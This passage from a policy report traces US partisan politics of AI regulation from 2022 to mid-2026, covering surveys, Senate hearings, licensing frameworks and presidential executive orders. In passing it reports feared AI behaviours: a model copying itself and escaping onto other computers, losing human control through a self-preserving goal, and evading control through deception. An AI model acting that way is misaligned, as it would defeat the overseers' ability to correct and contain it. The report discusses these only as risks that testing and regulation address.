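In Idaho, an ACLU witness told the committee about a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in Medicaid decisions. Legislators who had opposed the bill became more interested because the discussion had widened from bail to government use of AI in general. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another fight over policing. These shifts seem to have helped, but the evidence that anyone planned them is weaker. The researchers infer strategy mainly from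 what people said at hearings, and the Colorado sponsors may have included schools simply because they were worried about schools.

The parties can also divide over AI when it becomes attached to an old dispute, and the political scientist Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to become partisan mainly this way. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) summarizes work by another political scientist, Chinnu Parinandi, who finds that party alignments help determine which states adopt AI policies for consumer protection and which adopt them for economic development.

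The case studies cover only five bills, all of which became law, and this probably makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. Most state AI bills of the time did not become law. In a legislature where neither party can act alone, a bill that splits the parties usually dies. Colorado's insurance bill split the parties but passed because one party had enough votes. Similar bills may have failed elsewhere.

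### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) used larger samples in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* and could compare opinion before and after ChatGPT's release. They surveyed random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials from places with more than 1,000 residents, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. They put the same questions to a new sample the second time, so the results cannot show whether any particular official changed their mind.

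Officials from both parties mostly expected the same effects from AI. Across both years, 83% of officials thought it would increase surveillance and 69% thought it would increase misinformation. Of 17 questions about AI's effects, the parties differed significantly on only two, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were more pessimistic on both. Of 15 questions about specific federal policies, they differed on all but two, stricter data privacy rules and a ban on police use of facial recognition.

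The table shows the estimated gap between Republican and Democratic officials in 2022, with a minus sign where Republicans gave lower answers. Officials answered on a five-point scale, and Hatz and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and type of community. Their model places independents midway between the parties, so the gap shown here is twice the coefficient they report.

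| Question | Gap, in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| AI will increase misinformation | +0.09 (not significant) |
| AI will make a great-power war more likely | −0.02 (not significant) |
| AI will improve quality of life | −0.32 |
| AI will improve physical health | −0.36 |
| Regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair | −0.61 |
| Government should regulate AI | −0.73 |
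| Bias audits for AI used in hiring | −0.77 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | −1.32 |
| Universal basic income | −1.72 |

The widest gaps are on taxes and welfare, which the parties disputed long before anyone proposed them as responses to AI. The gap on AI safety rules is about a third as wide as the one on universal basic income. Overall, 72% of officials supported such rules, and the gap doesn't mean that most Republicans opposed them.

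Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Republican officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%. Among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. On the five-point scale, the estimated rise was about 0.66 for Republicans and 0.37 for Democrats. The overall increase is statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' increases is not, so it is less certain that the parties converged than that support grew. Democratic support also had less room to grow because it started at 75%.

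Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT is a plausible cause but cannot rule out others. They found no significant change in support for any specific policy. Republican officials may have become more open to regulation in general without settling on a version they liked. But each official saw only five of the 15 policies, which left about 170 answers per policy in each year, too few to detect a modest shift. Many officials may also have lacked firm views. Over half did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

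Neither team asked officials about human extinction or loss of control over AI. The closest question in the survey of state legislators was about autonomous weapons, on which the parties were 36 points apart. The closest question for local officials was about great-power war, which 56% thought AI would make more likely, with almost no difference by party. The parties may have differed more on weapons because that question was about a military program, on which they already have different instincts, while the war question was only about an outcome.

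## Congress in 2023 and 2024: joint hearings, joint proposals, few laws

As in the state legislatures, members of Congress widely agreed that AI was risky but agreed less about what to do. In the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, Republicans and Democrats held hearings, published plans and sponsored bills together. Some of these plans would have required licenses for the most powerful AI models, but no licensing requirement became law.

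### Altman's testimony

The best-known hearings took place in the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Between May 2023 and September 2024 they held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". The witnesses at the first, on May 16, 2023, were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry.

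The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, shows that nine Democrats and four Republicans questioned the witnesses over almost three hours. Only one senator from each party explicitly raised the possibility that AI could kill everyone or end humanity. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that this was not Altman's worst fear. When pressed, Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

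The Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it anyway and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us". He then asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's, and Kennedy replied that he wasn't sure he agreed. Kennedy's question shows that a politician could fear both AI and its regulation, as many Republican voters did in that year's polls.

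Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. But the risks he listed near the end of the hearing were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. Other senators asked about songwriters' rights, local newspapers, languages other than English and the power of a few large companies. Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate, but wanted time for the problems that more capable systems would bring.

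Senators' views on a new agency did not line up by party. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licenses. When Montgomery said IBM saw no need for one, he told her he couldn't understand that view of perhaps "the most transformative technology" ever. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, also considered an agency essential. Hawley was doubtful, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he preferred to let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmaneuver even ten new agencies unless Congress gave them money and scientific expertise.

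Hawley, a Republican, pressed the witnesses hardest about a six-month pause in AI development, asking whether it would help companies develop safety standards. Blumenthal objected that the rest of the world would not wait, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody was going to pause. A few weeks later, YouGov found more support for a pause among Republican voters than among Democratic voters.

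### The later hearings

Catastrophic risk took up much more of the second hearing, on July 25, 2023. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes two of them. Amodei told senators that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. Bengio warned that people could lose control of AI in as little as a few years if a system had a goal that implied preserving itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, began as an attempt to collect a handful of quotations about extinction, but its compiler found that a "surprising amount" of the hearing was about that and related topics.

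The two leaders of the subcommittee still emphasized different things. In *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from his office, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned people to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it". A release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted his questions about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chain security and the offshoring of jobs. Blumenthal told those in the room that they were seeing "bipartisan unanimity", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI*. Hawley praised the hearings too, but asked, "Will Congress actually do anything?"

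The third hearing, in September 2023, dealt with legislation, and the next two with journalism and election deepfakes. Witnesses at the last hearing, on September 17, 2024, included Helen Toner, by then at Georgetown University, and former employees of OpenAI and Google (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, coded the statements made at all six hearings by theme and argues that senators heard mostly from the industry they meant to regulate. She finds that industry witnesses promoted three ideas that senators then took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are defending American values by building it. For example, Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, while Blumenthal listed curing cancer among its productive uses without the same caution.

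Leach's evidence about who spoke is weaker than her summary suggests. She says ten of 16 participants represented industry, but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses, which matches the lists for the six hearings. Her table labels Marcus and Bengio as partly industry, though Marcus spent much of his testimony criticizing AI companies. She quotes only Democratic senators, so her study cannot show whether industry's ideas appealed more to one party. She also claims that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power, which is hard to reconcile with the plan he and Hawley published in September 2023.

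### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on September 8, 2023, four days before the third hearing. It was a list of principles for a future bill. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Much of the framework had appeared three months earlier in an outline that Hawley circulated alone, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) describes.

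| Subject | Hawley's outline, June 2023 | Joint framework, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Licenses to create generative AI models | Licenses for sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses, under an independent oversight body |
| Liability | A way for individuals to sue over harm from AI | Lawsuits by individuals, plus enforcement by the oversight body |
| Foreign rivals | No imports of Chinese AI technology and no American help for China's AI | Export controls and sanctions to limit transfers to China, Russia and other adversaries |
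| Personal data | Stiff fines for collecting sensitive data without consent | Consumer control over how AI systems use personal data |
| Children | Restrictions on offering or advertising AI to them | "Strict limits" on generative AI involving them |
| Transparency | No separate principle | Disclosures to users and researchers, labels on deepfakes and a public database |

Licensing was the most ambitious part. Under the text published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register if they developed general-purpose models like GPT-4 or models for uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risks, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit license applicants, and it might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also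 track AI's effects on the economy, including employment.

The framework left difficult decisions for later. At the first hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had asked Altman how a law should define the models that need a license. Altman answered that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, but that he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. The framework used neither threshold. It also did not specify which test results would cause a developer to lose its license, and it did not mention extinction or loss of control. It covered both GPT-4 and facial recognition, so it could appeal to people worried about very different dangers.

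Congress would ensure that people could sue when an AI system violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognize. It would also clarify that AI companies could not invoke Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The export limits would cover AI models and the hardware for training and running them. Under the transparency rules, developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and independent researchers would get the access they needed to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI. A company that used AI for an important decision, such as one that went against a consumer, would have to tell the person affected and offer human review.

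### Why a Republican backed licensing

It was unusual for a conservative Republican to support a licensing agency, since only a minority of Republicans had favored an FDA-style agency in Monmouth's January poll. Hawley had doubted in May that an agency would work, but by June 7 his outline called for licenses.

His reasons had more to do with corporate power than with catastrophe. He told Axios that AI would probably end up "in the hands of corporations and governments", so individuals needed real power of their own. He wanted Congress to act before the companies could organize against it, as he thought they had done on social media. At the September hearing he complained that Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world", according to PYMNTS' *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. Democrats on the subcommittee said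 much the same about social media. In his first statement in May, Blumenthal had described social media as a moment Congress "failed to seize".

The framework also addressed some of Hawley's objections to agencies. It included strict conflict-of-interest rules, meant to stop the industry from capturing the oversight body, and the right to sue that he had proposed in May, so injured people could still go to court if regulators failed. Hawley never explained his change of mind in quite these terms, but the framework is what one would expect from a senator who distrusted both the companies and their likely regulators.

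Microsoft was one of those companies, and its president, Brad Smith, testified in favor of the framework and of a federal agency to license high-risk models, as Duball and LaCasse report in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*. His support fits a worry Marcus had raised in May, that heavy rules could keep out small firms while large ones carried on much as before. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, urged senators at the same hearing to avoid "half measures" and to consider banning some AI systems. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) reports that the libertarian-leaning group Americans for Prosperity and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that licensing would stifle innovation and competition.

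Other Republicans thought Congress should address data privacy before AI. At a separate hearing on the same day, Jerry Moran of Kansas called it "a bit annoying" to be discussing AI when Congress had failed to agree on a data privacy law. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had worked on privacy for a decade, wanted such a law to be the "first step". Neither opposed AI regulation itself, and Duball and LaCasse describe Moran as fully in favor of it.

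Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley did not turn the whole framework into a bill in that Congress. They did introduce a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican, objected.

### Schumer's forums and the Senate roadmap

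Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, meanwhile formed a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They organized nine "AI Insight Forums" to teach senators about AI, instead of holding ordinary hearings. The first took place behind closed doors on September 13, 2023, the day after the hearing on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and more than 60 senators took part, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

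Hawley objected that such meetings let monopolists shape the rules in their favor. Kramer Levin reports complaints that only technology companies had been invited, though Duball and LaCasse mention civil society groups as well. Hawley had been suspicious of Schumer since June. He welcomed Schumer's interest because the majority leader could bring a bill to the floor, but thought "skepticism is merited given his track record" on social media. He also insisted that any AI bill would have to pass through his subcommittee. Much of the friction in the Senate that year was between these two bipartisan groups rather than between the parties, and it concerned who would write the law and how openly.

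Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024, after nine forums. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense and left most legislation to the Senate's committees. It also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the passage Wasil and Durgin quote, the four senators acknowledged that experts did not agree on a definition. They encouraged committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and then develop "an appropriate policy framework". The group had not agreed on a rule to address those risks.

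### A framework for extreme risks

In April 2024 four other senators sent Schumer's group a more specific proposal, a framework for reducing extreme AI risks. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent aligned with the Democrats. They warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could one day help foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated criminals develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

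The framework addressed a narrower danger than the one Bengio had described to the Judiciary subcommittee. It dealt mainly with people using AI as a weapon, and much less with AI escaping human control. That may have made it easier for Republicans to support, because it treated AI as a national security problem, and the federal government already controls dangerous materials and technology on those grounds. Republicans could support it without reopening the argument about regulating ordinary business.

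Its remedies were still demanding, though they would have applied only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing. They covered the sale of advanced hardware and the training and release of models. Developers would have had to notify the government before training such a model and get a license before deploying it. The senators left open whether a new agency or an existing department should be in charge. The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill in December 2024. About two weeks later, that Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

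A different licensing plan seems to have been weakened before it became a bill. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems* relays a Politico report that Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, intended to require licenses for deploying advanced models. The bill they introduced in April 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act, instead relied on voluntary standards and gave legal authority to a federal AI safety institute that would help write them. It also directed federal officials to seek common standards with like-minded countries. Either the senators changed their plan or the early report was wrong.

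### The House task force

House leaders of both parties set up their own task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. Some members took catastrophic risk seriously. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI would end humanity, because "one in a 1000 happens".

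The task force published its report in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations by its own count. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, describes the report as 253 pages long with 85 recommendations. Beyer told NOTUS that "all 24 of us co-sponsored" the ideas.

The technology was still changing, so the members recommended small steps, which made agreement easier. They wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in the industries they already oversaw, and did not propose a general licensing system like Blumenthal and Hawley's. They set out the advantages and disadvantages of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject, and recommended further study. Preemption later became one of the issues the parties fought over hardest.

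### What became law

By the end of July 2023, members had introduced more than 20 AI bills, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By the end of the Congress, they had introduced well over a hundred. The proposals ranged from a national commission on AI to a rule from Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, that would have required a disclaimer on everything generative AI produced. No bill setting safety rules for private developers of frontier AI became law. Congress did put AI provisions into its annual defense bills, but these mostly concerned the government's own use of AI.

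The table shows what had become of the main joint efforts by the time the Congress ended.

| Joint effort | Leading members | Binding on AI developers? | Result by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill denying AI companies Section 230 protection | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Yes | Blocked by Cruz (R) |
| Framework for U.S. AI Act | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Yes | Not introduced as a bill |
| Extreme-risks framework and bill | Romney (R), Moran (R), Reed (D), King (I) | Yes | No vote |
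| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | No | Approved in committee, no vote in the full Senate |
| Senate roadmap | Schumer (D), Heinrich (D), Rounds (R), Young (R) | No | Advice to committees |
| House task force report | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | No | Advice to the House |
| Take It Down Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | No, mainly on people who post images and on online platforms | Passed by the Senate only |

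The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, became law in 2025 after the House passed it by 409 to 2. It addressed a harm that already had identifiable victims, and it did not require a new agency or licenses for AI models. Its lead sponsor was Cruz, who had blocked Hawley's liability bill. He was evidently willing to regulate some uses of AI, but not to expose its developers to more lawsuits.

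### How much the agreement was worth

Democrats who took part remember the parties cooperating. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS in 2026 that "a lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt", and he blamed President Trump's hands-off approach for setting Congress back. By then, NOTUS had classified most Republicans in Congress as generally positive about AI and most Democrats as generally critical.

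The less flattering explanation is that the agreement lasted because members never had to cast a difficult vote on it. It may have been the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson and her colleagues suspected behind some state laws. In the 118th Congress, a senator could attend a forum, praise a hearing or sign a report without imposing any requirement on companies. Party leaders backed the roadmap and the task force report, but these were advisory. The binding proposals came from smaller groups, and none reached a recorded vote of the full Senate. Hawley tried to pass one quickly, but a member of his own party blocked it.

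Some senators' support seems to have gone beyond pseudo-consensus. Hawley gained little obvious advantage with his party by backing licenses and lawsuits, and Moran and Romney endorsed rules that many businesses would have disliked. Blumenthal and Hawley also kept working together after the 118th Congress. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to a federal evaluation program and bar them from deploying their systems until they complied, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). If they had merely been going along with a popular cause, they would probably have dropped it by then. Their persistence is little evidence about the other 98 senators, however, and the few Republicans who supported binding rules were not a random sample of their party.

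The lack of laws is also weak evidence that the parties disagreed, because Congress often fails to pass bills that both parties say they want. Members of both parties had called for a national privacy law for years without enacting one, and Axios attributes the failure of similar social media bills to aggressive lobbying. AI bills could have failed for the same reasons. The Senate never held a recorded vote on licensing, which would have shown how many Republicans sided with Hawley and how many with Cruz.

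## The federal executive's AI policy from Biden to Trump

Congress passed no binding safety rules for frontier AI, so most federal policy on it came from presidents. A president can act within weeks, but only under powers Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel an executive order on his first day in office. Presidents also lead their parties, so when Joe Biden made AI safety part of his program, he signaled to Republicans as well as Democrats where his party stood on it.

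### The voluntary commitments and the 2023 order

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that determine what a trained model does) from theft, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments were not legally binding, so opponents of regulation had little to object to.

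Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), went further. Its strictest part concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such threats were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third is one of the catastrophic risks Bengio had described to senators in July.

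The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop these models. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Altman had proposed a self-replication test to the Senate that May.

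Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold at the time. Owners of data centers able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the centers' location and total computing power. A data center with exactly that capacity, running constantly at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

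These provisions only required companies to report. The order created no licensing requirement and gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly on its tests. It was therefore much weaker than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework or the plan that Romney and three other senators proposed in 2024, both of which had Republican sponsors.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. This let him impose duties on private companies without a new law.

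Most of the order dealt with other matters. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The order's eight guiding principles included support for workers through collective bargaining, consumer protection, privacy, and consistency with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Because the order covered both self-replicating models and discrimination in housing, anyone who repealed it over the housing provisions would also repeal the rules on self-replicating models.

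Vice President Kamala Harris linked the two subjects even more closely. Two days after Biden signed the order, she spoke in London around the time of a summit Britain had called to discuss catastrophic risks. Fortune (2024) recounts that she asked whether losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for an elderly man. Her argument may have appealed to Democrats who cared more about present harms than about extinction, but it also made it easier for Republicans to see AI safety as another part of the Democratic program.

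### What Republicans objected to

Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) relays reports that some Republicans and technology companies tried to stop Biden from using the Defense Production Act. This objection was to the legal method, so someone could hold it and still believe that companies should test their models. According to the Washington Examiner, other critics thought the order was too strict and feared that it would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

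Republican support for the order varied by provision in Ipsos polling from the fall of 2023, which Defense One also cites. More than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, including standards and tests to make sure AI systems are safe. Republicans were less supportive of its measures on AI in criminal justice and health care and of more research funding, and only 39% supported making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the United States.

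At a campaign rally in late 2023, Donald Trump promised to repeal Biden's order. He also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Defense One points out that the order did not deal with social media moderation, apart from encouraging watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. Trump's pledge linked AI to a dispute his supporters already cared about.

The Republican platform of July 8, 2024 made this promise the party's position. The Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal the order, which it called "dangerous", because the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The two-sentence passage appears in a chapter on the economy, between promises to defend Bitcoin mining and to develop manufacturing in orbit.

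Neither of the platform's reasons for opposing Biden's order is an objection to testing models for dangerous abilities. The complaint about innovation could apply to the order's reporting requirements, and "Radical Leftwing ideas" seems to refer to its provisions on equity and bias. The Republican National Committee did not explain further when Defense One asked. Republican voters could learn from the platform that their party opposed the order, but not whether it opposed safety tests.

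Democrats took the opposite side in their platform that August. They listed the order among Biden's achievements, though technology was not one of their main priorities, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the Democratic and Republican Parties Say About Tech Policy*. The platform, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), also credited the administration with seeking standards for "extensive testing of powerful AI models to ensure safety before public release". Both parties now had an official position on the order, which had not been true of any AI safety measure a year earlier.

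The position was new even to Trump. A Brookings Institution expert quoted in Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* said his first-term orders on AI had been "fairly well received". Some critics, though, thought they paid too little attention to risks. Smith (2025) writes in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Trump barely mentioned AI during the 2024 campaign. In his longest discussion of it, with the YouTuber Logan Paul, he worried that a deepfake could start a nuclear war. "We have to be very careful with it," he said, but he also thought the United States had to stay ahead of China.

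Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Defense One that by acting alone Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" and stopped the growing momentum for a bipartisan law. The claim that Biden politicized the issue is plausible, since the Republican platform named him when it attacked the order. The claim about momentum is harder to accept, because the House task force, the extreme-risks framework and the Senate roadmap all came after October 2023, and Republicans helped create each of them.

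In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) puts more of the blame on AI safety advocates. In his view, they pushed for binding rules before the dangers were visible, gathered allies who made the cause look partisan, and failed to protect what they had won. He thought they should have concentrated on building expert government institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST. But he feared that even the institute was vulnerable because of its association with Biden's order.

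### Revocation and renaming

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, a few hours after taking office. The order he used, Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions, also canceled dozens of Biden's other measures on many subjects. Three days later, Trump signed Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, which people sometimes mistakenly credit with the revocation. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write a plan for AI within 180 days.

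Much of the work required by Biden's order was finished before Trump revoked it. In 2024, someone at a technology trade association told Defense One that, apart from ending the continuing reports under the Defense Production Act, repeal would probably be "inconsequential" because so many deadlines had passed. If that was right, the main practical effect of the revocation was to end those reports, the only part of the order that bound frontier developers.

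Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and that countries would not win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry and insisted that American AI stay free of ideological bias. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. In 2023, the same suspicion had led Hawley to want tougher rules. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

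In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship. The center was still responsible for evaluating models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to it for security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Leicht was right that the institute's tie to Biden would cause it trouble, and that an institution would be harder to get rid of than a rule.

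The administration published its AI Action Plan, which CIO Dive reported contained more than 90 federal policy actions, on July 23, 2025. Trump declared that day that "America is going to win" the AI race. Along with the plan, he signed three orders, listed in Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One was about building data centers faster and another about exporting American AI. The third, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, directly contradicted Biden's principle on equity. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), frontier models the government buys would have to reflect "objective truth" instead of "top-down ideological bias". The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

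The Trump administration dropped the equity provisions of Biden's AI policy but kept more of those on catastrophic risk. Its AI plan called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security dangers, screen orders for synthetic DNA that might be used in weapons, and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, all of which Biden's administration had pursued. The compulsory reports lapsed, but testing continued by agreement with the companies. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws.

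### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's next major step looked more like Biden's. He had planned to sign an order on frontier models on May 21, 2026, and the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to the ceremony. He postponed it out of concern that the policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says the postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and from technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version of the order. Mitchell calls the abandoned draft broader than the signed order, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls it "nearly identical".

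The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process in which officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building will qualify. If it will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. These partners could then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers exploit them. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government could see a model earlier than news reports suggested when they described a month of vetting before public release.

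The table compares what the two presidents' orders meant for frontier developers.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that the NSA director designates after classified tests |
| Main dangers | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
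| Compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| License needed for release? | No | No |

The law firm Arnold & Porter called the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That is a fair description, though companies were already letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. The new order lets government experts examine models directly, which Biden's reporting rules did not. A danger is easier to hide in a report than in a model that experts can examine, but a company with something to hide can choose not to take part.

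The order does not mention bias or equity, and it treats AI as a security problem, much as Romney's group had in 2024. In an unusual reassurance to industry, it says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a compulsory license or permit for new AI models, though Congress could still create one. The administration had moved toward government testing while repeating its opposition to binding rules of the kind Hawley and Blumenthal wanted. Voters in both parties seemed ready to go further. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, AIPI's poll the following week found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats would support a formal government review before the wide release of the most advanced models.

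### Disputes with AI companies

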